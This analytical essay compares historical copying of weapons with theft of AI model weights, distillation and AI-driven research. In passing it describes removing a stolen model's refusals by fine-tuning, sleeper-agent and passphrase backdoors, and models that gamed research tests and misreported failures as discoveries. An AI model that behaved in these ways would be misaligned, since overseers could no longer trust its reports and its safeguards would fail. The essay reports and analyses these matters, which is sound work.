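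The claim about copying has held up better. The J-20 took about 20 years to go from the start of the project to service, roughly as long as the F-22. The WS-15 engine, which China began in the late 1990s, may still not be in regular use. In 2014, Lewis had already credited China's progress to sustained spending on research and better manufacturing as well as espionage. This evidence fits the view that China had to build an industry before it could match a modern fighter.

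Theft may still have helped China, even though China took as long as the United States to develop its fighter. American engineers began the F-22 with experience of the F-15 and F-117, while Chinese engineers had mostly built versions of Soviet aircraft from the 1950s and 1960s. If China started much further back and needed the same time, it probably gained something from foreign technology. The Gillis took the equal development times as a sign that copying had failed, but they did not estimate how long China would have taken without that technology.

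The evidence that could settle much of the argument is secret. Engine overhaul records would show whether Chinese factories have mastered the hardest processes, radar measurements would show how stealthy the J-20 is, and project records would show which problems the stolen files solved. A war would reveal some of this, but the result would also depend on pilots, missiles and how many aircraft each side had.

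### The American copy of an Iranian drone

If complexity is the main obstacle, a country with a strong industry should be able to copy a simple weapon easily. The United States recently copied one to make LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks builds for about $35,000 (Fortune, 2026). American commanders say they modelled it on Iran's Shahed drones, and *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) identifies the original as the Shahed-136. American forces confirmed on 28 February 2026 that they had used the copy against Iran.

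Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told reporters of the Shahed, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" (EurAsian Times, 2026). But Sandboxx reports that LUCAS began as a practice target that imitated the Shahed's basic shape and performance. A target has to fly like the original but can have different parts inside, so LUCAS is probably a much looser copy of the Shahed than the Tu-4 was of the B-29.

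American engineers already knew how to build small aircraft, engines and navigation systems. They mainly took from Iran the idea that a cheap, slow drone was worth having. In his 2019 interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He was thinking partly of drones that need elaborate communications, but a drone that flies to a fixed target and explodes needs little of that communication.

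Mass production has been harder than copying. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce LUCAS (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). That July, the official in charge of building up the American drone industry admitted that the industry's total output was still a fraction of Ukraine's (Reuters, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). The government was also tightening its rules on using American-made parts, which makes it harder to expand production quickly.

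The Pentagon is now changing the design as well. It has chosen the company Machina Labs to develop a metal airframe for a new drone of the same class (Singsit, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*, 2026). Machina also has a $9 million contract to show that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote sites (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026). These projects modify the drone and how it is made, and it is too early to know whether anything more original will follow.

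### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out LUCAS for that reason. Its ratings are rough, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

| Copy | Prior skill | New materials and processes | Own designs beside the copy | Complexity | Leader's pace | Later original work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | high | many mastered | yes, including jets | very high | fast | Tu-16, Tu-95 |
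| RD-45 | high in piston engines | alloys mastered slowly | yes, at Lyulka's bureau | fairly high | fast | mixed: VK-3 failed |
| K-13 | fairly high | partly mastered | yes, at another bureau | low | moderate | R-60, R-73 |
| First atomic bomb | high in physics | mastered | yes, but slowed | high | fast | 1951 bomb, Layer Cake |
| R-1 | high in theory | many mastered | yes, the R-2 | high | slow at first | R-7 |
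| J-11B | low at first | airframe and radar early, engine late | yes, at Chengdu | very high | slow | J-20, J-15T |
| Soviet chips | fairly high | partly mastered | little | high | very fast | little |

A weapon's complexity is a poor predictor of whether its copiers went on to innovate. Soviet designers did original work after copying both the very complicated B-29 and the simple Sidewinder. Complexity did affect how long the copying took and how many factories it required.

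Prior skill made copying easier. The Xian engine factory lacked it and got little from Rolls-Royce's drawings and training. But a state can also acquire skill while it copies, if it has enough time, as China did. China's J-20 entered service 25 years after the first Su-27s arrived.

Mastering new processes and keeping designers at work on their own projects seem to matter most. A factory that learns to rivet a pressurised cabin can use that skill in any later bomber, while the drawings of a B-29 are useful mainly for building another B-29. Designers who work on their own aircraft get practice in choosing between alternatives, which a copier rarely has to do. These designers didn't need to be in the same organisation as the copiers. Lyulka and Bisnovat, for example, kept working on engines and missiles while other bureaus made the copies.

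This pattern is still weak evidence. Soviet chips are the only clear failure in the table, so anything unusual about them could be the explanation. Their designers did little original work, but they also faced the fastest-moving leader and had poor materials and no large civilian market. The table cannot show which of these mattered most. The result is also partly circular, because a country whose designers do original work is already doing part of what counts as innovation.

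### Few cases and no control group

Most of these copies are famous because they worked or because something impressive followed. Historians have written much less about copies that a ministry cancelled early. By the CIA's count, thousands of Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s, but the table contains only seven cases from two countries. It also leaves out the smaller arms producers that Krause described, most of which never escaped their dependence on foreign suppliers. If those producers also had their own designers, that condition would look much less important.

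We also cannot know what would have happened without the copy. Tupolev might have built a good bomber from Samolet 64, or he might have spent five years waiting for its radar. The closest we have to a controlled comparison is between the engine designers Klimov and Lyulka, who worked in the same country at the same time, but Lyulka's head start on axial engines confounds it.

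## Where stolen model weights resemble a captured weapon

### The public record

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a leading AI model's weights as of December 2025, when they wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts from more than 30 countries. None seems to have been confirmed since.

Thieves have taken other things from AI companies. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) described three cases. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how the company developed its technology. Linwei Ding took large amounts of confidential material from Google, much of it about its TPU chips, and an American court convicted him in January 2026. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

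Also in April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to only a few users, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This let the group use the model but did not give them a copy of its weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice. Klaus Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, more than four years after he gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). A company at that level may stop criminals but probably not a capable state.

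Without a known case to study, anyone comparing weights with captured weapons has to rely on reasoning and on related evidence.

### What the weights leave out

A file of weights shows the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. It doesn't list the training data or record the training steps and failed experiments. Similarly, a panel from a B-29 showed its thickness but not the load Boeing had designed it for.

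Banerjee raises an important objection to this reassuring picture. Anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's methods too.

This is a strong objection, because the methods are often easier to move. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. Copying four terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about nine hours, and somebody might notice. A valuable training method may fit in a sentence or two of an internal message, and researchers remember such methods when they change employers. The thieves at OpenAI, Google and Mercor took methods, data or chip designs, and nobody has reported that they took weights.

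A thief could still end up with the weights and little else. Developers have to put a copy of the weights in every data centre that serves customers, but they can keep the training code and experimental records elsewhere, so a hacker who broke into one of those data centres might get a working model without finding out how it was trained. Even a thief who read the company's messages would learn only what its staff had written down.

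### What developers have built on published weights

Open-weight models are the best evidence of what people can do with weights alone. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so someone who downloads the model is in much the same position as a thief. The downloader is somewhat better off, because developers often publish software for running the model and papers about how they made it.

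Operating a downloaded model is fairly easy for a competent organisation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models, used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate a break-in. It ran the model on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data left its systems. China's military has ordered dozens of systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

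Modifying a model takes more skill, though it costs far less than training one from scratch. Developers have adapted open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. DeepSeek took several small models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family and trained them on answers from its own larger model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while the largest of the modified Qwen models scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. DeepSeek could do this because it already had R1 and people who knew how to train models.

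There is much less evidence that a company can learn to train a better model by having the weights. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu can download their rivals' open-weight models and read their papers, but Epoch AI found that both still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training. If they could learn from the weights what those experiments were meant to discover, they could skip most of them. The weights of the best models might reveal somewhat more, but they would leave out the same kinds of information.

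### Chips, power and software

Running a stolen model requires chips, electricity, and software that divides the work among the chips. A large country could easily run one copy. The chips must hold all the weights in memory, and an Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a four-terabyte model needs at least 29 of them. Serving millions of people takes far more chips. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because such a state lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices.

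China has more chips than Russia but far fewer than the United States. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. China would have about a fifth as much capacity for running a stolen model as the United States. The real difference may be smaller, since Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad.

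The thief's chips may also be the wrong kind. Google runs its models largely on its own TPUs, so a thief with Nvidia chips would have to rewrite some of the software, much as Tupolev's engineers had to adapt American designs to Soviet sheet metal. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced chip factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1945, when it had the design of the plutonium bomb but hardly any uranium.

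### How quickly a stolen model ages

On 22 April 2026, Toner gave GPT-5.4 as an example of the most advanced AI. Suppose a thief had copied it that day and needed two months to get it running well. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, already discussed GPT-5.5 on 2 June, so OpenAI would have been at least one release ahead before the thief could make much use of the copy. By that count, the stolen model would have been more outdated than the Tu-4 was when it entered service.

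Counting releases exaggerates the problem, because one version may be only slightly better than the last. A better measure is how long the thief would have needed to build an equally good model. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If so, a Chinese company that stole the best American model would have something better than its own models for about seven months. If preparation took two months, the company would have five left to use that advantage.

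Some warnings therefore look exaggerated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that an adversary who stole weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". That could be true of a country that is years behind, but Chinese developers do not seem to be that far behind.

The seven-month average covers only models that companies have released. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be worth more, especially if it speeds up AI research. If a thief took a model six months before its release, the advantage would last about six months longer. The thief could also keep training the stolen model so that it becomes outdated more slowly, though that would take skill and more chips.

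Chinese developers act as if older models lose value quickly. According to CNAS, MiniMax was collecting answers from one of Anthropic's Claude models when Anthropic released a newer one. Within 24 hours, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model.

### Distillation and the taker's own skill

MiniMax wanted the answers for distillation, which means training its own model on them. Many companies legitimately distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Distilling a rival's model without permission is the closest thing to weight theft with a substantial public record.

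A company that distils an American rival's model sees only the answers it asks for, and the rival can block its accounts. A thief with the weights could produce as many answers as its chips allowed. Distillation therefore gives a rough minimum for how much stolen weights could improve the thief's own models. One advantage of distillation over theft is that the American company's chips produce the answers.

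In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1. In September, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, from Tom's Hardware, put Alibaba's training queries alone at 151 million.

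Besides training on a rival model's answers, companies can copy its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from their training data, or use it to grade their own model's work.

American officials and researchers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse six companies of this and call distillation the core of their development strategy. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She pointed to their own innovations and to the other ways they might obtain American secrets.

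The NSA, CISA and FBI infer distillation's importance mainly from the scale and sophistication of the effort. This is good evidence that the companies value distillation, but it doesn't show how much it improved their models. Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case their dates are wrong.

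Anthropic has separately accused seven Chinese companies of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures do not measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation.

CNAS makes a more careful case that distillation matters. It argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a serious mistake if they put this much effort into something that didn't work. It also thinks the gains last, because other Chinese developers can distil from the improved model and each generation gives the next a better start. But even CNAS expects China to remain a follower, though "an even faster follower". It also concedes that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

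Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that distillation helps a company but isn't enough for it to catch up. It might let a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, but the leading American companies have about ten times as much as many of their Chinese rivals. Models also learn to reason partly by trial and error on difficult problems, and a company that distils still has to prepare those problems and run that training itself.

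It is unclear whether China is catching up. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say China's open-weight models are closing the gap. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening. Neither trend would settle the argument about distillation, because a shortage of chips also holds Chinese companies back.

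Just Security notes that the benefit of distillation probably depends on how well a company can use the resulting data. DeepSeek is well placed to use it because its researchers have devised their own methods for reducing the memory a model needs and for training models to reason. In this respect, it resembles the Soviet design bureaus that worked on their own aircraft and missiles while copying foreign ones. A company without such researchers could run a stolen model but might get little further, as happened at the Xian engine factory with the Spey.

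### Lessons from the atomic spies

Fuchs and Hall could describe the basic design of the plutonium bomb fairly briefly because it was an abstract idea. AI companies have ideas like this too, but researchers disagree about how much they matter. Some think existing methods will produce far more capable systems if developers just use more computing power. If they are right, stolen ideas would help a rival little, because its main problem would be a lack of chips. If progress instead depends on new methods, a single stolen sentence describing one could be extremely valuable.

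Rivals can sometimes rediscover an idea without spying. Epoch AI reports that after OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other companies built similar models within months. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Both groups had the advantage of knowing that a solution existed, as Soviet physicists did after the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954.

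Engineering detail takes much more space to describe. Even with about 10,000 pages from the atomic spies, Soviet chemists had to learn much of their process from their own mistakes. Training a large model also involves many small adjustments, even when the method is well known. A hacker could copy the files that describe these adjustments much faster than a spy could photograph that many pages, but engineers would still have to make the adjustments work on their own chips.

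Stolen knowledge can also weaken controls on materials. The spies' reports on plutonium helped Kurchatov get around Western control of the world's good uranium. Similarly, American export controls limit China's supply of advanced AI chips, but a stolen method for training models more efficiently would let Chinese companies do more with the chips they can get. Distillation already does this to some extent.

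The hardest thing to steal is research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth trying. Researchers develop it largely by working with people who already have it. Taste matters because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and a team with poor taste wastes much of it. A company can hire people with good taste, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China.

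Kurchatov also had to worry that the Americans had planted false information. The NSA, CISA and FBI now advise AI companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the answers are less useful for training. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already check for such tampering, as Kurchatov's colleagues did.

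## Where stolen model weights differ from a captured weapon

The Soviet Union needed some 900 factories and institutes to reproduce the B-29, whereas a thief who has a model's weights can reproduce the model by copying a file. The thief can also change the model's behaviour fairly cheaply and use the model for research on a better one, which nobody could do with a captured bomber.

### A file copies exactly

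A computer can check a copied file against the original by comparing their checksums, short codes that depend on every digit in a file. If even one digit is wrong, the codes will almost certainly differ. Soviet engine makers had no check this reliable for their turbine blades. The thousandth copy of a file also works as well as the first, so a thief can reproduce a model without the kind of process knowledge whose absence delayed the copied engines.

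A thief can also keep a model while selling it to several countries, whereas Ukraine could sell China a Su-33 prototype only once. Banerjee suggests that some countries might pay more than $100 million for the weights, though he doubts they are worth that much if free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He also thinks a government is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because it would suffer diplomatically if the world learned of the theft.

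But the thief's chips limit how many copies can work at once. If each copy needs 29 chips, a thief with 2,900 could run 100 copies, and making more copies of the file would not get more work done. In 1948 the Soviet air force had to wait for Kazan to finish its bombers, whereas a thief could make as many copies as it wanted but would have to wait for inference compute. The thief would also need the same chips for experiments and for training its own models.

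### Changing a model without being able to build one

To modify a weapon, engineers usually have to understand how its parts affect one another, as Tupolev's did when they changed the B-29's guns.

Engineers can fine-tune a model without knowing what any particular weight does. They collect examples of the answers they want, and software compares them with the model's answers. The software calculates which way to adjust each weight to bring the two closer, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many times.

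Distilling a model takes far less data than training one from scratch. According to Epoch AI, a few billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, whereas Alibaba used about 18 trillion to train its Qwen models.

Of the changes a thief could make to a model, removing its safeguards worries people most. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making biological weapons. They can also monitor how customers use a model and block those who misuse it. A thief running its own copy avoids this monitoring, and Banerjee expects that it could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. Captured weapons did not raise this problem, since a weapon such as the B-29 had no built-in limits on who could use it.

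But fine-tuning works best on tasks that a model can already nearly do. Epoch AI suspects that models improved by distillation do better on particular tests than in general use. OpenAI's small "mini" models, for example, often do worse at recalling facts. A thief could probably make a stolen model better at Chinese law or at finding faults in missile software, but would need new training methods or much more computing power to make it much more capable at everything. A country with stolen weights can therefore modify a model years before it could train an equally good one itself, whereas Shenyang had to learn to build the Su-27 before it could turn it into the J-11B.

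### Copying without understanding

Tupolev's engineers could pick up a part, see what it was attached to and usually work out what it was for. A thief can read every number in a file of weights without learning what any of them does, because each weight's effect depends on billions of others. Researchers have worked out what some parts of some models respond to, but nobody can inspect a large model's weights and list everything the model will do.

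Like the thief, the model's developer largely cannot explain why each weight has the value it does, because training sets the weights automatically. Boeing's engineers chose the thickness of each panel and could explain why. In this respect, the thief is not as far behind the developer as Tupolev was behind Boeing. But the developer has training records and test results, which help it guess how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

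A thief could therefore copy unwanted behaviour without noticing it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions researchers who created "sleeper agent" models, which seemed harmless in tests and misbehaved later. The article warns that China could sabotage American models this way. An American developer could also plant a hidden response to catch a thief. Banerjee describes training the model to react in an unusual way to a secret passphrase. If a suspicious model appears on the market, the developer types in the phrase and sees whether it reacts.

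The thief would be very unlikely to guess such a phrase. If it has 12 words from a list of 2,000, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possibilities. However, the trick works only if the developer can access the stolen model, so it would not expose a government that used the model in secret. Further training might also weaken the response.

Kurchatov's colleagues could check the stolen bomb design with calculations and experiments because they understood the physics. A thief has no comparable way to calculate whether a model is trustworthy and has to rely on tests, which cover only the situations testers think of. This is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because developers rely on similar tests and use their models anyway. A cautious thief could also limit a stolen model to work that people can check.

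### A model that does research

Tupolev's engineers could learn from a B-29, but they had to design the Tu-16 themselves. A stolen AI model could help develop its own successor, because it can write code, run experiments and analyse the results. AI companies already use their models to develop new ones.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to measure this. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and deciding who led a piece of work is partly a matter of judgement. Claude's share could also grow without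 the research speeding up.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also said AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

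The doubling is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. AI's share of the credit is also disputed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share to less than half. The argument rests on a sensible inference about what Anthropic had reason to do.

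Tests of AI models on research give mixed results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine copies of Claude. The copies worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of computing power, and closed 97% of the performance gap the project was meant to close. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week.

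Models did much worse in Epoch AI's tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods. Newer models that had probably seen the paper still could not fully match its results, so the technique was hard to implement as well as to invent.

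Both models that had not seen the paper also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and one described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A thief would copy this habit too and would need skilled researchers to catch the false results, so absorptive capacity would still matter.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In an earlier round of tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried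 to automate Epoch*).

The results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic chose which project to publish, and that project had a measurable goal. The models Epoch AI tested had to improve on an already strong method or do work that needed more judgement. Current models seem to speed up skilled researchers considerably but are poor substitutes for them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also warns that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that most of it comes from what companies choose to release.

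### What theft does to the gap

A simple model with assumed numbers can show how much a research assistant of this kind might help a thief. Suppose that each developer progresses at a base rate set by its staff and chips, multiplied by the help its best AI model gives:

rate of progress = base rate × help from the best model

One point is the progress the leader would make in a month without AI, so the leader's base rate is 1 point a month. The thief's base rate is 0.5, which is about right for a thief with equally good researchers but a fifth of the computing power, roughly China's position relative to the United States. This estimate uses a formula quoted by Tadepalli, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, and 0.2^0.45 is about 0.5.

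The thief's own best model multiplies its progress by 1.5, and the leader's current model multiplies progress by 2. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests that a step of this size is realistic. In that pilot, people tried to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. By Tadepalli's formula, making all research labour 1.8 times as productive would multiply progress by about 1.4 if computing power stayed the same, slightly more than the factor of about 1.33 that separates 1.5 from 2.

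The leader starts 12 points ahead, a lead it built in six months at 2 points a month. The thief then steals the leader's current model. Six months later, the leader deploys its next model, which triples its base rate.

The table shows the leader's lead in points. In the middle column, the thief can keep improving the stolen model at its own rate of progress. In the last column, the thief can't improve the stolen model but can use it to help develop its own.

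| Months after the theft | No theft | Thief improves the stolen model | Thief only uses the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 26.25 | 12 | 21 |

The theft wipes out the lead, but the leader immediately starts to rebuild it. While both use the same model, the leader gains 2 points a month and the thief gains 1, so the lead grows by 1 point a month. Once the leader has its next model, the lead grows by 2 points a month. Even in the thief's better case, the leader is 12 points ahead again after nine months.

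The theft still leaves the thief much better off. In the middle column, it puts the thief 14.25 points ahead of where it would otherwise be. Of these, 12 come from the stolen model itself and only 2.25 from the faster research that model made possible. The thief already had a fairly good model of its own, so a better one made a limited difference to its research.

The numbers probably overstate how well the thief would do. They are based on the assumption that a model helps both sides equally, but as Epoch AI points out, the companies with the most chips can run more copies of their best models on their own research. The leader also has practice using its models this way. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of that information may be about how to get good research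 out of a model, and a thief with only the weights would lack it.

### One step or a way round the research

The Cipher Brief argues that stolen models could help China reach long-term technological parity with the United States and draw on billions of dollars of American research. Epoch AI's analysis, by contrast, argues that copying mainly helps a company catch up, and that only new algorithms and better data give it a chance of overtaking.

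The example gives some support to both arguments. Without the theft, the thief would have needed 16 months to match the stolen model, gaining 12 points at 0.75 a month. The theft lets it skip all of that work, although the leader had been only six months ahead. But each theft gives only a one-time gain. To improve further, the thief must do its own research, at half the leader's base rate, or steal again, and stealing alone would never put it ahead of the leader.

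A stolen model might also contain some of the missing research. Banerjee points out that if a developer trained the model on its internal documents, a thief could learn some of the company's secrets by asking the model questions. Engineers copying a captured engine had no similar way to learn how its metal was heat-treated. The developer can prevent such leaks by leaving its internal documents out of the training data.

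The disagreement depends mostly on the thief's base rate. Suppose the thief had more staff and chips than the leader and a base rate of 1.2. With the stolen model, it would gain 2.4 points a month to the leader's 2. It would finish the next model in five months, while the leader would need six, so one step would be enough to overtake. A thief with half the leader's base rate will fall behind again unless something slows the leader down.

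Acceleration makes these gaps harder to judge. In the example, the leader's first 12-point lead took it six months of work. Nine months after the theft, a 12-point lead takes only four and a half months because the leader is moving faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. It is far from certain that the acceleration will compound, but if it does, a thief only a few months behind could still face a far more capable rival.

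### Why an unreleased model may be the greater prize

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Thieves may gain more from stealing an unreleased model than one already on sale, because they can often use a released model through an ordinary or fraudulent account and distil it by training their own model on its outputs. Epoch AI notes that a company could keep its best model to itself, in which case outsiders could not distil it.

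In the example, suppose the thief waits and steals the leader's next model on the day the leader starts using it, in month six. The thief is then 19.5 points behind, so it gains 19.5 points instead of 12, and its research goes twice as fast as before. Three months later the leader is 4.5 points ahead, compared with 12 if the thief had stolen the older model at the start.

Banerjee also suggests a thief might get only one chance, because developers would tighten security after a theft. If so, the thief has another reason to wait for a model that is especially good at research. Banerjee imagines a future model that speeds up AI research fivefold, and thinks a lagging country that stole it would find it much easier to overtake the leader.

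The gain might be much less than fivefold if only the researchers' own work went faster. By Tadepalli's formula, progress would be about 2.4 times as fast if research labour became five times as productive and the computing power for experiments stayed the same. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 2 times. A thief short of chips would gain less, about 1.8 times by the same formula if it had to move half its chips from experiments to running the stolen model.

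In the example, the leader's best protection is that it uses its new model too. A developer might reasonably delay doing so, perhaps to test whether the model is safe. Suppose the leader had built a model that sped up progress fivefold, but kept using the older one that doubles it. A thief that stole the new model and had half the leader's base rate would progress at 2.5 points a month to the leader's 2, and would slowly close any remaining gap. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. A company that follows this advice has more reason to guard the models it is holding back.
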